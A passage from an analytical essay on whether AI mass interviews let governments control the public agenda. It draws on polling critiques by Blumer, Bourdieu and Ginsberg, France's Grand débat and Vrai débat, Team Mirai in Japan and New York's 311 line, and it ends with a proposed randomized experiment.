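Opinions often do not exist until someone asks about them, as Verba acknowledged. A person who has never thought about pension reform still has to choose an answer in a poll. In a ten-minute interview, the interviewer might ask the same person for a reason, then for an example, then what should happen in a case the reason does not fit. By the end, the person may have noticed that two of her views conflict, or that she objects to one clause of a bill rather than all of it.

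A language model suits this role because it does not get bored, and because people need not fear looking ignorant in front of a neighbor. Schneier and Sanders imagine an interviewer that also answers questions about the subject and challenges people's thinking. Someone who has worked out a view this way might go on to express it outside the interview, in a letter or at a hearing.

However, an interviewer that helps people think can also influence what they think. A ban on loaded wording, like the one Wuttke and colleagues used, limits both this influence and the help the interviewer can give. An interviewer that challenges people may help them more, but if a party or a ministry runs it, the choice of which answers to challenge could steer people toward that organization's views.

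Supporters have to assume that respondents finish an interview with views that are more their own than the ones they started with. Neblo reports that AI interviews can bring out better reasoning but may also polarize people by strengthening their bias toward what they already believe. He expects more from discussions among citizens who disagree, which one-on-one interviews cannot offer.

The argument would be much weaker if two carefully neutral interview guides led similar people to different conclusions, because the conclusions would then depend more on the guides than on the people. It would also be much weaker if most respondents returned to their old answers within a few weeks and could not say why.

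## The case that the agenda stays with the governor

Even if an AI interviewer is patient, neutral and good at drawing people out, the city council that commissioned it still chooses the subject. This objection draws on ideas older than language models: a theory of what voice is for, a theory of how issues stay out of politics, and a long debate over opinion polls. Some of the objections to polling don't apply well to AI interviews, though, because the critics who made them had no reason to consider an interviewer that follows up on people's answers.

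### Why voice includes pressure

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things people can do when a company, party or state that serves them gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. He defined voice broadly, to include petitions to the managers in charge, appeals over their heads to someone who could replace them, and protests meant to stir up public opinion.

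These activities show managers that something has gone wrong and make it unpleasant for them to do nothing. The pressure matters to Hirschman's question of how declining organizations recover, because an organization can know about a fault for years without repairing it. A bus company, for example, can know without interviewing anyone that its last bus is always late, and still not fix the problem.

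By this definition, someone who complains to an AI interviewer hoping to change something is exercising voice, but only a weak form of it. She doesn't know whether anyone else made the same complaint, she hasn't threatened anything, and her words go to the people she is complaining about.

In a later look at his theory, Hirschman wrote that voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money, but he also discussed cases in which the effort itself becomes a benefit. A resident who spends her evenings organizing tenants may enjoy the work, and she gains allies, practice and a reputation as someone the council has to deal with. A ten-minute interview takes much less time and effort, but she gains none of these things from it.

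### Keeping issues off the table

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s often studied local power by examining who got their way in disputed decisions. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, for urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses people who get their way by keeping a dispute from coming up. They imagined a professor who decides to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears colleagues will think him disloyal or expects to be the only one who objects. The minutes would not record the conflict.

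A year later they called this "nondecision-making". People with power confine decisions to "safe" issues by shaping what the community values and believes, and by controlling its institutions and procedures. An AI mass interview could hide a conflict in much the same way, and its thoroughness might make the omission harder to notice. A council with thousands of transcripts about bus timetables knows a lot about its residents and may easily assume it knows what they want.

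The theory is hard to test because it concerns things that did not happen. If a town never debates rent, officials may have kept the subject off the agenda, or residents may not care about it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control from the "mobilization of bias", the tendency of ordinary rules and habits to favor some issues over others. A mayor who orders interviews about buses because she fears what people would say about rent is exercising covert control, but a transport department that asks about buses because buses are its job isn't hiding anything. Residents who wanted to talk about rent are no better off in the second case, but they need a different remedy. Voters can punish a mayor for evasion, whereas the transport department may only need to be told to pass on what it hears about rent to the people in charge of housing.

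AI interviews could provide evidence that this theory has lacked. Before mentioning any subject, an interviewer could ask a random sample of residents what the town should deal with, and researchers could compare the answers with the council's agenda. But somebody has to commission those interviews, and a governor who benefits from a gap between the two has little reason to do so.

The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* suggests broader participation and better-informed participants as a remedy. Interviewing thousands of people broadens participation in one sense, but the entry is about participation in making decisions.

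Dahl himself later made control of the agenda one of his five criteria for a democratic process, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). The others are inclusion, effective participation, enlightened understanding and voting equality at the decisive stage. A people could have all four and still not govern itself if someone else decided what it voted on. In *Agenda Democracy* (2023), Carpenter wants political scientists to reconnect the study of agenda-setting with democratic theory. He also argues that an agenda is more than the list of final policy choices. This matters here because an issue can disappear long before anyone drafts a policy.

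Dahl meant his criterion for a democratic process as a whole, though, not for every meeting or consultation within it. He also allowed citizens to delegate control of the agenda as long as they could take it back. An interview that covers only buses is no more undemocratic than a parliamentary committee on transport. The criterion does count against AI interviews if they become the main way residents reach the council and residents cannot add a subject.

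### The older quarrel with opinion polls

The sociologist Herbert Blumer told a meeting of American sociologists in December 1947 that pollsters might not be studying public opinion at all. In the paper, later included in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), he argued that society consists of groups with unequal influence, such as unions, companies and farmers' organizations. Public opinion forms as these groups clash, and it has an effect when they press it on decision-makers. Pollsters instead treat society as separate individuals who all count equally. Blumer thought this was fine for predicting elections, because every ballot counts equally, and for finding out which toothpaste people buy. He did not think success with elections proved that polls could capture public opinion on everything else.

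He argued that an official who reads a poll can't tell how well organized the people behind a percentage are, how much they care, or whether they are going to get "vociferous, militant, and troublesome". An AI interviewer can find out some of this by asking a respondent whether she belongs to a tenants' association, how much the rent bothers her and what she has already done about it. But her saying she would join a protest is weak evidence that she will, and the interview does not make her part of a group that the council has to take into account.

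Blumer's account also implies that people without organizations hardly contribute to public opinion, since it consists of the views that officials feel they must consider. This is the inequality that worried Verba. Blumer insisted that he was describing how public opinion works, not how it ought to work. When he turned to reform, he favored organizing people who see that they have an interest in an issue over counting everyone equally. That would have done little in the short run for Verba's welfare recipients, who had a strong interest in their program but little organization.

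In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) attacked three assumptions behind polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are equally valuable, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found fewer than twenty from 1960 to 1963, but more than two hundred from after May 1968, when student protests had made education a political problem. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or the teaching should change. Bourdieu concluded that the questions reflected the concerns of people in power, and that anyone studying polls should ask who can afford to pay for them.

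Open answers do more to solve another problem he raised, that people may answer a different question from the one the pollster had in mind. If a pollster asks about "structured" education, some respondents hear a political question and others a moral one about how to bring up children, and the pollster adds their answers together. An AI interviewer can ask respondents what they mean, but the misunderstanding can return during coding if the software sorts a moral answer into a political category.

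Bourdieu also objected that pollsters collect opinions from isolated individuals. In a crisis, he thought, people choose between groups and the positions those groups have already taken. An AI that interviews each person separately has the same defect. Bourdieu suggested that a more realistic survey would abandon neutrality, tell people where various groups stand and let them place themselves among those positions. An AI interviewer's guide could list the groups' positions, but whoever wrote the guide would decide which groups to include.

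### Ginsberg's four changes

In *The Captive Public* (1986), the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg argues that polling changed public opinion in four ways, all of which made it less dangerous to governments. The chapter with this argument appeared in French as *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (2001).

Before polls, people had to spend time, effort or money to make an opinion known. Pollsters took over that burden. People with strong views are more willing to take it on themselves, so letters and marches give them extra prominence, whereas a poll mixes them with a much larger number of people who hardly care. Opinion therefore looks milder in a poll, and a government can treat it as what Ginsberg calls a "collective statement of permission". Richard Nixon's administration did this when it answered protesters by appealing to a "silent majority". Ginsberg points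 out that many of these Americans were silent because they had no firm opinion.

This criticism applies only partly to AI interviews. The commissioner pays for the software and the analysis, but respondents spend ten minutes or more of their own time. The interviewer can also distinguish someone who supports a war from someone who hasn't thought about it. If the commissioner posts an open link, self-selection again favors the people who care most. Verba considered this a bias, but from this point of view it is a remnant of voluntary expression. Much of the difference disappears, however, if an analyst reports only the percentage of interviews that favored a policy.

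Polls also turned opinion from something people did into something they thought. On the evening of April 27, 1831, a London crowd demanded that householders light their windows in support of electoral reform, and broke the windows of those who didn't, including the Duke of Wellington's. The government didn't need a survey to learn what the crowd wanted. With polls, a government can discover discontent before anyone acts on it, and then give way or try to change people's minds.

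Ginsberg's best example is a federal conservation agency that met hostility and sabotage in the American South. Government opinion researchers found that the agency had disrupted established ways of life and violated local ideas of right and wrong. The agency kept its policy, used the findings to develop better ways of persuading people, and eventually finished the project without further resistance. His example of the national commission on the urban riots of the 1960s is weaker. He says the commission used surveys of Black Americans to design programs that would change their attitudes, and did not call for changes in the institutions they were protesting against. But the commission's report is best known for blaming white racism and calling for large public programs in jobs, schools and housing.

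An adaptive interviewer with open answers would have helped the conservation agency even more. Officials would learn not only how many people oppose a project, as they do from a poll, but also why, and which arguments might win people over. The same knowledge would help officials who wanted to change the project, and Ginsberg accepts that governments sometimes give way when polls show opposition. In *The Perils of Polling*, however, he emphasizes persuasion, and quotes the Clinton pollster Dick Morris to the effect that the purpose of a poll is to change the argument for a program, not the program. Interviews with open answers serve both purposes well, so how they are used depends on what the governor wants to do.

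A third change concerned who could speak for the public. Politicians used to ask union leaders what workers thought, but polls let them bypass the leaders. In 1947, polls suggested that union members cared much less than their leaders about the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions. This encouraged some legislators with many union members among their voters to support it. Nixon's administration later concluded from polls that it could safely ignore the unions' objections to many of its policies. Ginsberg agrees that polls gave a more representative picture of workers' opinions than union leaders did. But he argues that workers lost influence as a result, because organizations are much better than individuals at making governments act on an opinion.

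AI interviews have the same effect and may well strengthen it. After a closed poll, officials still needed organizations to explain why their members objected and what would satisfy them. An AI interviewer collects these explanations too, so a council may see less reason to meet the tenants' association. Respondents also don't hear each other, so a tenant won't learn that forty others have the same problem with the same landlord. We the People avoided part of this by letting participants vote on each other's ideas, though voting did not make them an organization.

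But if union members really didn't mind the Taft-Hartley Act very much, legislators who believed the polls were listening to the right people. Influence is hard to defend when it depends on nobody checking what the members think.

Finally, polls turned opinion from an assertion into a response. Whoever pays for a poll chooses its subject, which someone writing an angry letter would choose for themselves. To show how much these subjects can differ, Ginsberg looked at Gallup's national polls from a turbulent period. In 1970, the United States saw at least 44 major antiwar protests and about 40 outbreaks of racial violence. That year, Gallup devoted 5% of its questions to Vietnam policy and two out of 162 to race relations. In 1971, two of its 194 questions concerned race relations and none concerned student protest, but 42 were about preferred candidates and election prospects. Someone who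 relied only on these polls would have thought Americans cared mainly about who would win elections.

AI interviews differ from polls more on this point than on any of Ginsberg's others. A respondent can make her own assertions as well as answer questions on the subject the commissioner has chosen, but she has little freedom to change that subject.

Ginsberg's own figures also make it doubtful that polls tamed the public as much as he suggests. The protests of 1970 came after more than three decades of regular national polling. He acknowledges that polls do not prevent unrest, noting that Poland's communist government commissioned many surveys without achieving stability. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *History of mass public opinion and the political process*, a review of his book, he also thinks polls, referendums and above all elections made governments more responsive, and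 that the public benefited.

### A hypothetical town

In a hypothetical case, a city council has an AI interviewer question 10,000 residents about the bus service. Of these residents, 3,000 think rent is the city's worst problem, but only 600 mention it. The software that codes the interviews has categories for fares, routes, timetables and safety, so it files remarks about rent under "other". The council receives a ten-point summary that omits rent.

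| Step | The choice that removed the issue | What remains of the concern about rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interviews | None yet | 3,000 people, or 30% |
| Interviews | Questions only about buses | 600 mentions, or 6% |
| Coding | No category for rent | Remarks somewhere in "other", with no separate count |
| Summary | Ten points, none about "other" | Nothing |

If the only change were that the coding software had a category for rent, the council might read that 6% of residents had mentioned it, a fifth of the true share. It might also read nothing about rent, because ten complaints about buses could easily be more common. If the only change were that the summary described what was in "other", the council would learn that some people had talked about rent, parking and potholes, but not how many had talked about each.

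Changing the questions would make the most difference. If the interviewer began by asking about the town's biggest problem, up to 3,000 people might name rent. The software would still file their answers under "other", but a competent analyst would probably investigate if that category contained almost a third of the respondents.

The losses also differ in whether anyone can reverse them. The 600 remarks are still in the transcripts, so a councillor or journalist with access could find and count them. Because the other 2,400 people left no such remarks, even an honest reanalysis would put concern about rent at 6%.

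Nobody in this town has to be dishonest. A transport department that wanted better buses might well write this guide and choose these categories. But if 600 tenants marched to city hall, every councillor would know about it by the evening. When the same 600 people mention rent to a chatbot at home, they become part of a leftover category. (Many of them would not march, of course, which is one reason why officials take a march more seriously.)

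The omission could also do harm later. If tenants marched, the council could reply that it had interviewed 10,000 residents and hardly anyone had brought up rent. It would be using the interviews much as Nixon's administration used polls, and it might sincerely believe this reply.

Still, one set of interviews about buses is not evidence that a council controls the agenda, because the council may have asked about housing in the spring. A fairer test would adapt Ginsberg's count of Gallup questions. Researchers could list every subject the council had interviewed people about over several years and compare it with the subjects residents name in answer to an open question. If rent came first among residents but never appeared on the council's list, the critics would have a strong case.

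### How defenders can reply

Respondents can object during the interview, and in the example 600 of them in effect did. In a closed poll about buses, none of them could have brought up rent. A council could make objecting easier by having the interviewer end by asking what else it should have asked about. If the council also published the transcripts, as Team Mirai does, anyone could see that residents had rejected the question. These are advantages over a poll, but they mostly help people confident enough to change the subject in an official interview, and the people Verba worried about are probably less likely to do that.

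Defenders can also point out that someone frames every channel. One person writes a petition that others sign, organizers choose the slogan of a march, and editors choose which letters to print. As Blumer observed, many members of a group may not understand or share the view that its leaders express for them. Someone who answers an AI interviewer at least uses her own words. These points are true, and the pure, spontaneous speech that some critics contrast with interviews hardly exists. Critics could more defensibly argue that a town has many organizers but only one council. If a petition leaves out rent, tenants can start another, but they can't start another official interview.

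They might be able to start an unofficial one, however. Austin and colleagues calculated a direct cost of less than a cent per interview, so a tenants' association could question thousands of people about rent. Early polling was much less open to people without money. According to Ginsberg, newspapers and magazines with ties to conservative causes and to middle- and upper-class organizations sponsored most of the first American polls. Before the election of 1896, for example, the *Chicago Tribune* surveyed about 14,000 factory workers and tried to show that 80% of them preferred the Republican, William McKinley. Bourdieu thought that a party should help people produce their own questions instead of giving them answers, and cheap interview software could help with that. A tenants' association would still have to find respondents, though, and the council could ignore its report.

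The remaining reply is that interviews need not replace protests or elections. Blumer allowed that a poll of the whole population might serve as a "corrective supplement" to the pressure of organized groups. But interviews could weaken protest without replacing it, because people may believe the interviews instead. Ginsberg notes that when polls conflict with other signs of public opinion, the polls almost always carry more credibility. In 1999, Republican leaders in Congress cited letters and phone calls in support of removing Bill Clinton from office, while polls found that the public opposed it. Nearly every commentator believed the polls. They were probably right to, since people who write to Congress are not a random sample and the pollsters had asked about removing Clinton. In the hypothetical town, the council would be claiming the same credibility for its interviews even though it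 never asked residents about rent.

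## Who chooses the questions and the moment

In the hypothetical town, the subject of rent disappeared mainly because the council had commissioned interviews about buses. But whoever commissions AI interviews can give respondents more or less say over the topic, and in some consultations respondents have had a lot.

### From fixed questions to open channels

The table below ranks designs by how much the respondent controls, from least to most. An interview guide with probes ranks low because the commissioner still writes the main questions.

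| Design | What the respondent decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | Which of the listed answers to give | Closed polls; the closed questions in France's Grand débat |
| **Guide with probes** | Wording, reasons, examples | Team Mirai's AI interviewer; both Anthropic studies; most of the German migration interview |
| **Broad opening question within a set topic** | Which part of the topic to discuss | We the People; Bowling Green; the first question of the German interview |
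| **Topic the respondent picks** | The subject, within wide limits | Team Mirai's Idobata; France's Vrai débat |
| **Channel the respondent opens unasked** | The moment, and often the subject | Petitions; protests; New York's 311 line |

The large AI mass interviews so far all use a guide with probes. Anthropic's December study gave people more room than most, since they could wish for anything that AI would provide. Team Mirai's interviewer began more narrowly, with a yes-or-no question about shrinking the Diet.

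By December 2025, Team Mirai had set up the AI interviewer for about fifteen topics, and voters who cared about other topics had to wait or use another tool. *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026) therefore overstates what the AI interviewer allowed when it describes voters in Japan as already speaking to politicians "on precisely the issues they care about."

The description fits the party's open manifesto better. People can propose changes to it through the chatbot Idobata or directly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Schneier and Sanders report that in July 2024 a GitHub user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to infants. Anno added it to his platform within a day. No interview about the size of the Diet could have produced that suggestion, even with skillful follow-up questions. Idobata can hold a conversation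 on a subject the citizen has chosen, so the technology doesn't require a commissioner to set the topic.

People who choose the subject may still have little influence over what happens to it. The party accepted 348 of the roughly 9,700 suggestions for one version of the manifesto. It accepted 190 of those made through the chatbot, or about 2%, and most of the two hundred or so that came by other routes. The chatbot was easier to use and brought in many more suggestions, but not many more that the party wanted. People who know how to use GitHub may write more precise proposals, or may simply correct more typing errors.

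### The interview of October 18

The respondent who resisted the AI's questions about proportional representation argued that the Diet had to show it was capable of reform, and that cutting seats would be a way of doing so that the public could easily understand. The AI asked which seats should go, but the respondent cared more about whether politicians could be seen to do anything difficult at all.

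This respondent departed from the interviewer's framing, and the published transcript records what they said instead. This one case refutes the claim that respondents are always confined to that framing.

One session can't show how often this happens. Schneier and Sanders chose it to illustrate what the tool can do, and they acknowledge that some of the other sessions are neither sincere nor substantial. Someone who answers two dozen times in forty minutes is probably more willing than most people to argue with an interviewer. The respondent also replaced the question but talked about the seat cut throughout, so the session can't show what the AI would have done with a remark about rents or pensions.

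Since Team Mirai publishes its sessions, a researcher could randomly sample a few hundred of them, count how many respondents reject a question or bring up another subject, and note whether the AI follows them or steers them back.

Although Team Mirai chose the questions, other politicians had largely set the agenda. According to Jiji Press' *Nippon Ishin Says Cutting Diet Seats Must for Coalition* (2025), the leader of the party Nippon Ishin announced on October 17, the day before the interview, that he would not join a coalition without a cut of about 10%, or fifty lower house seats. On October 20 his party and the Liberal Democrats signed an agreement that included the cut, as Japan Press Weekly's *Koike* (2025) reports. Team Mirai, which then had a single seat in the Diet, picked a subject that larger parties were already fighting over. A small party that wants its interviews to matter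 immediately has to ask about parliament's current business.

### Two debates in France

A better test would compare people who answer a government's questions with people who write their own. France came close to this comparison in early 2019, though without AI interviewers.

The yellow vests, a protest movement named after the safety vests that French drivers must keep in their cars, began with anger about fuel prices. Priscillia Ludosky started a petition in May 2018, and on November 17 protesters gathered at more than 2,500 places. President Emmanuel Macron responded with the Grand débat national, a consultation with local meetings, books of grievances and a website. Some yellow vests thought the government had taken control of the consultation, so they set up a rival site, the Vrai débat, or "real debate".

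Macron and his government chose four themes: taxes and public spending, the organization of the state and its public services, the ecological transition, and democracy and citizenship. In his open letter, Macron asked more than thirty questions and added that they did not exhaust the debate (Présidence de la République, 2019). One question was which taxes should be lowered, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Macron letter bids to quell French yellow vest anger*.

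"No questions are banned," Macron wrote in the letter, but he also insisted that the government would not reverse earlier reforms or key measures from his 2017 campaign, according to the South China Morning Post's *President Emmanuel Macron tries to quell ‘yellow vest’ unrest with 2,330-word letter*. Critics objected that this ruled out bringing back the wealth tax on households with more than €1.3 million. People could talk about the tax, but the government had already announced that it would not act on what they said. A leaflet from a small town, Ville de Volvic's *Le grand débat national*, repeats that no subject of general interest was off limits but tells residents that the debate was not for personal or very local problems, which are the ones ordinary people know most about.

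Social media discussions provide independent evidence that the wealth tax mattered to the protesters. Cabanac, Kay and colleagues, a team centered on the University of Toulouse, had been reading yellow vest discussions since the autumn. In *Recherche publique, Gilets jaunes et Vrai/Grand débats*, they recall that they had already found demands to restore the tax, raise low wages and keep public services in their first reports, from November 2018. This passive sensing picked up a demand that the government's consultation had ruled out.

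The government had also received advice against much of this. The prime minister had asked the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent authority, to help prepare the consultation. Its president, Jouanno (2019), accepted in *Mission d'accompagnement et de conseil pour le Grand Débat National* that the government could name four themes, but wanted it to leave room for any others that people raised. She advised against announcing "red lines" and had reservations about using questionnaires as the way into the debate. After a controversy about her salary, two ministers, rather than the commission, took charge of the consultation, with five guarantors to watch over its independence.

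Both websites ran on software from the same company, Cap Collectif, so the technology cannot explain why their results differed, though many other factors could.

| | Grand débat, online | Vrai débat |
|---|---|---|
| **Organizer** | Government | Yellow vest collective |
| **Subjects** | Questionnaires on four themes | Participants' choice, under broad headings |
| **What people could do** | Answer closed and open questions | Make proposals, argue about them and vote |
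| **Dates in 2019** | Launched January 15, closed March 18 | January 30 to March 3 |
| **Written contributions** | 567,000, averaging 300 words | 119,000, averaging 60 words |
| **Press coverage** | About 800 articles for each one on the Vrai débat | Mostly word of mouth and social media |
| **Analysis of the text** | Private firms hired by the government | Three public laboratories, unpaid |

The dates for the Vrai débat come from the Forum Vies Mobiles, and most of the other figures come from the Toulouse team. The OECD's much larger count of 1.9 million online submissions to the Grand débat presumably includes people who only ticked answers. The number of people who took part is harder to establish. The Toulouse team estimates that about 4% of the population took part in the Grand débat in some form. The Connexion's *French Grand Debat gathers 2 million ideas* reports 25,000 proposals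 and a million votes for the Vrai débat, but one person could cast many votes.

### What people wrote

The most careful comparison covers only the environment. Brugidou, Suignard and colleagues, in *Un discours et un public « Gilets Jaunes » au cœur du Grand Débat* (2022), analyzed which words and themes were typical of each site. They work for the research division of EDF, the French electricity company, and some of the complaints they analyzed were about EDF.

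On the government's site, people wrote more about climate disruption, biodiversity and pollution. They also wrote in more moral terms, about becoming aware, changing habits and making an effort. On the yellow vests' site, people wrote more about speed cameras, food labels, slaughterhouses, prices, privatization, railway lines and smart electricity meters.

The questionnaire seems to have caused a good part of this difference. Its first question on the environment listed climate disruption, coastal erosion, air pollution and the loss of species as problems to choose from. A later question asked which solutions would be the simplest and most affordable for getting respondents to change their own behavior. People wrote about sorting waste, insulation and heating, and nearly all the themes about personal practices were typical of the government's site. Most of the themes about politics, farming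 and the economy were typical of the other site. A government that asks people what they could do differently at home shouldn't conclude from their answers that they hold themselves responsible for the problem.

The yellow vests' site also suggested topics to people. Its heading for this theme mentioned agriculture, which may explain some of their interest in food.

Beyond the environment, both publics defended public services and wanted blank ballots to count in elections. The Vrai débat stood out for demands to reform democracy, including through referendums. The government's pension reform came up in the Grand débat but hardly at all in the Vrai débat. The participants' ages may explain this difference more simply than the government's influence over the subjects discussed. In a survey of people who attended the Grand débat's local meetings, half were retired and the average age was 57.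 If the website attracted similar people, many of them would have been thinking about pensions even if the government hadn't raised the subject.

It is hard to say which demand came first in either debate. The Connexion lists spending power, lower sales tax on some goods and the minimum wage as the main preoccupations, far ahead of immigration and the environment, but the article also cites an opinion poll from mid-March, so the ranking may come from the poll. The votes in the Vrai débat would give a ranking, but Brugidou and colleagues analyzed the text without them. A theme can therefore be prominent in their results because people wrote about it a lot, whether or not others agreed. Still, if The Connexion's list is roughly right, the public's priorities differed from the government's, since none of the government's four themes was about wages.

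### The public or the questions?

The two publics were probably very different. In a survey of yellow vest groups on Facebook, 67% of respondents were in a precarious situation, twice the national average. At the Grand débat's meetings, 62% had a degree and 54% said they got by fairly easily on their household income. Neither survey covered the people who used the websites, and the websites had no questions about who their users were.

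A third site, Entendre la France ("Hearing France"), asked the government's questions through a chatbot on Facebook Messenger and attracted younger participants, so the public can be considered separately from the questions. About half of the participants also answered questions about themselves. Of those who gave their view of the yellow vests, 56% supported them.

Brugidou and colleagues used these answers to train software to predict from a text whether its writer supported the movement. It classified roughly two in three correctly. When they applied it to the environmental texts on the government's site, it labeled 36% of the writers as supporters. Errors this frequent tend to push such an estimate toward 50%, so the true share may be lower. However, the economist Benjamin Monnery estimated about 40% using another method.

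Although everyone answered the same questionnaire, the likely supporters wrote more about politics and the economy than the others did and less about their own habits, much like people on the yellow vests' site. Some yellow vest concerns therefore appeared in the answers even though the questionnaire did little to prompt them.

So the questions and who took part both affected what people wrote, but nobody can say how much each mattered, because the people who used the government's site didn't also receive the yellow vests' open invitation. The voting complicates the comparison further, since someone who knows that strangers will vote on a proposal may write a short demand rather than a long reflection.

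A consultation by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly in the French constitution, falls between the two. Its announcement, CESE (2018), lists six themes that had emerged in public debate over the previous weeks, but participants could also make their own proposals and vote on other people's. More than 12,000 people took part in the first two weeks. A state institution can therefore let citizens write the proposals. But according to CESE (2019), the leading proposals by then included tax breaks for renewable energy and more generous family benefits, which were not the main reasons people had protested on the roundabouts. When anyone can make proposals and vote, whichever group takes part in the largest numbers can set the agenda instead of the government.

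The French case supports the critics on one important point, that the wording of a questionnaire can change what a large public appears to care about, even when people have plenty of room to answer freely. It is weaker evidence about AI interviews, because no one followed up on anyone's answer. A good AI interviewer might have asked the person who wrote about sorting waste whether households were really the main problem, or it might just as easily have asked for more details about the recycling bins.

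### Before the decision, after it or never

The government wrote the questions for the Grand débat, but the protesters had a large part in deciding when it would ask them. The prime minister wrote to the commission on December 14, more than six months after Ludosky's petition went online but only four weeks after the first national day of protest. People complain and protest when they are angry, whereas a government holds a consultation when it finds one useful or can no longer avoid it.

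Once a government has decided to ask, it can use time to its advantage. In his April 8 speech on the results, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe (2019) said the debate had needed so long because the themes the government had chosen had to become established in public debate, and other themes that nobody had put forward had to emerge. The first reason is an unusually frank description of agenda-setting, and the second is close to what defenders of consultations hope for.

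Answers collected before a decision can still change it, while those collected afterwards can help officials carry it out better or sell it, as the surveys for Ginsberg's conservation agency did. Macron's consultation came before he had designed some measures but too late to change the reforms he refused to reopen. Jouanno wrote that in her commission's experience a debate always fails if people cannot discuss abandoning the project. She also predicted that red lines would empty the meeting halls or harden the opposition, but the halls did not empty. The Toulouse team estimates that organisers of similar consultations usually hope to attract about 1% of the population, and this one attracted about four times as many. People will apparently take part even when a government has told them that some answers won't count.

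The Toulouse researchers suspect that the consultation was itself the goal, a way to calm a crisis, because the government seemed to have no plans for using the results. They are not neutral, since they had offered to help with the analysis and lost out to private firms. But an AI interviewer would make it easier to use a consultation this way. A government that can question a hundred thousand people within a week can announce that it is listening the morning after a riot, before it knows what it would do with the answers.

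The interviews on the Diet bill took place before the vote. According to Jiji Press' *Nippon Ishin May Leave Govt if Seat Cut Talks Falter* (2025), the two ruling parties had still not submitted a bill on November 27. But the respondent of October 18 spoke during a negotiation between two parties that had not ordered the interviews. Respondents could affect what Team Mirai said about the bill, but they had almost no chance of affecting whether there would be a bill.

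Letting the commissioner pick the date has advantages, though. A council that votes on its budget in June needs to hear from residents in May. People who answer in the same week also react to the same news, so their answers are easier to compare. Complaints, by contrast, pile up after a storm, and officials can learn little from them about what residents will want later.

Abuse is hardest to detect when a governor never asks, because there is no transcript to examine. Residents need a way to raise subjects that officials would rather avoid, and it has to be open before officials think of asking.

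### A line that residents open themselves

New York City has a channel of this kind in 311, its non-emergency line, which residents can call at any time. In September 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called it with a question about a municipal identity card. The agent was friendly and quickly found a Mandarin interpreter, but 311 had no category for questions about the card, so the agent couldn't open a case. The agent could only pass the question on as feedback, with a reply due in fourteen working days, and the card arrived before then.

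*AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (Tang, 2026) argues from this small failure that cities should use AI to connect residents with the city worker responsible for their problem, so that the two can work it out together. Someone in the city government knew the answer, but Tang had no way to reach that person. The software would find the right worker without replacing them. The resident would decide when the conversation starts and what it is about, which is the reverse of an AI mass interview.

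Even so, the city decides which subjects residents can raise through 311. The official in charge of 311 told a city council hearing in April 2024 that an agency decides when a new type of request is necessary and then asks 311 to create the form (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). Council members had introduced bills to add categories themselves, including one for noise from sirens. Callers can therefore choose when to call but must choose their subject from a set list, whereas participants in the Vrai débat could raise almost any subject but only for five weeks. The agency also decides when to close a request. According to NYC311's *About NYC 311*, it does so with a note on how it resolved the matter, and the resident then gets a satisfaction survey.

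A language model can record a problem that fits no menu category, collect answers to the two or three questions a city worker would have, and count such cases so that the council notices when there are thousands. But AI can also make reporting harder. *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a frustrating encounter with the app's new AI search after a sewer backup filled an apartment building with a foul smell in the middle of the night. Software that stands between residents and the city also has some control over the agenda, whether or not anyone intended this.

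Some New Yorkers bypass 311. They film a problem, tag Mayor Zohran Mamdani and ask him to fix it. In WNYC's *Mamdani, Fix It!*, a woman whose street in the Bronx was pitch dark got streetlights two days after her video approached two million views. She chose the subject, the words and the moment, and her large audience put pressure on the city that a call to 311 would not have. However, most complaints don't get that much attention, and videos work better for repairs than for policy changes.

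Complaint lines are therefore a poor substitute for asking people about policy. They also overrepresent residents who know about them and expect an answer, which raises Verba's worry about people who stay silent again. A city could interview those people, compare what they talk about with what callers complain about, and ask why some subjects come up in only one group.

Tang would like New York to listen more systematically as well. Mamdani set up an Office of Mass Engagement in January 2026, but Tang finds that the city has mainly used it to bring people to hearings on rent and to rally them behind the mayor's priorities. Rent is the mayor's own issue, so he is eager to hear about it, unlike the council in the hypothetical town. Tang's model is Polis, the software that Taiwan used when new rules for ride-sharing divided the public. Participants agree, disagree or pass on statements that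 others have written. They cannot reply, so they gain little from insults, and statements that appeal to otherwise opposed groups stand out as shared proposals. Tang argues that the government does not control such a conversation. This is true of the statements, since participants write them, but someone had to choose ride-sharing as the topic before anyone could write one.

### An experiment that could settle it

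Researchers could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of who answers them by assigning people to questions at random, which nobody did in France. A city would invite a random sample of residents to an AI interview about what it should do next year. Half would get an interview guide written by city officials, and the other half one written by residents chosen by lot. The model, invitation, week and interview length would be the same for both groups. Coders would not know which guide a respondent had received.

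Every respondent would also say which problem the city should deal with first. Half would get this question at the start of the interview and half at the end, since earlier questions can affect the answer. If 30% of those asked at the start named rent but far fewer of those asked at the end did, the officials' guide would have led residents to give rent less priority. The researchers could then check whether rent appeared in the summaries from each half.

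With only one interview guide on each side, a clumsy question could decide the result. It would be better to have officials write ten guides and residents write ten. If the results differed as much among the residents' guides as between the residents' guides and the officials', then the choice of questions would matter more than whether the government had written them.

The interviews would be cheap. To reliably detect a difference between 25% and 30%, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each half, and somewhat more to allow for differences between guides. Austin and colleagues paid $3 per participant. At that rate, 2,500 people would cost $7,500, and the model would add about $20 at their estimated rate. Recruiting a proper random sample would cost far more than either.

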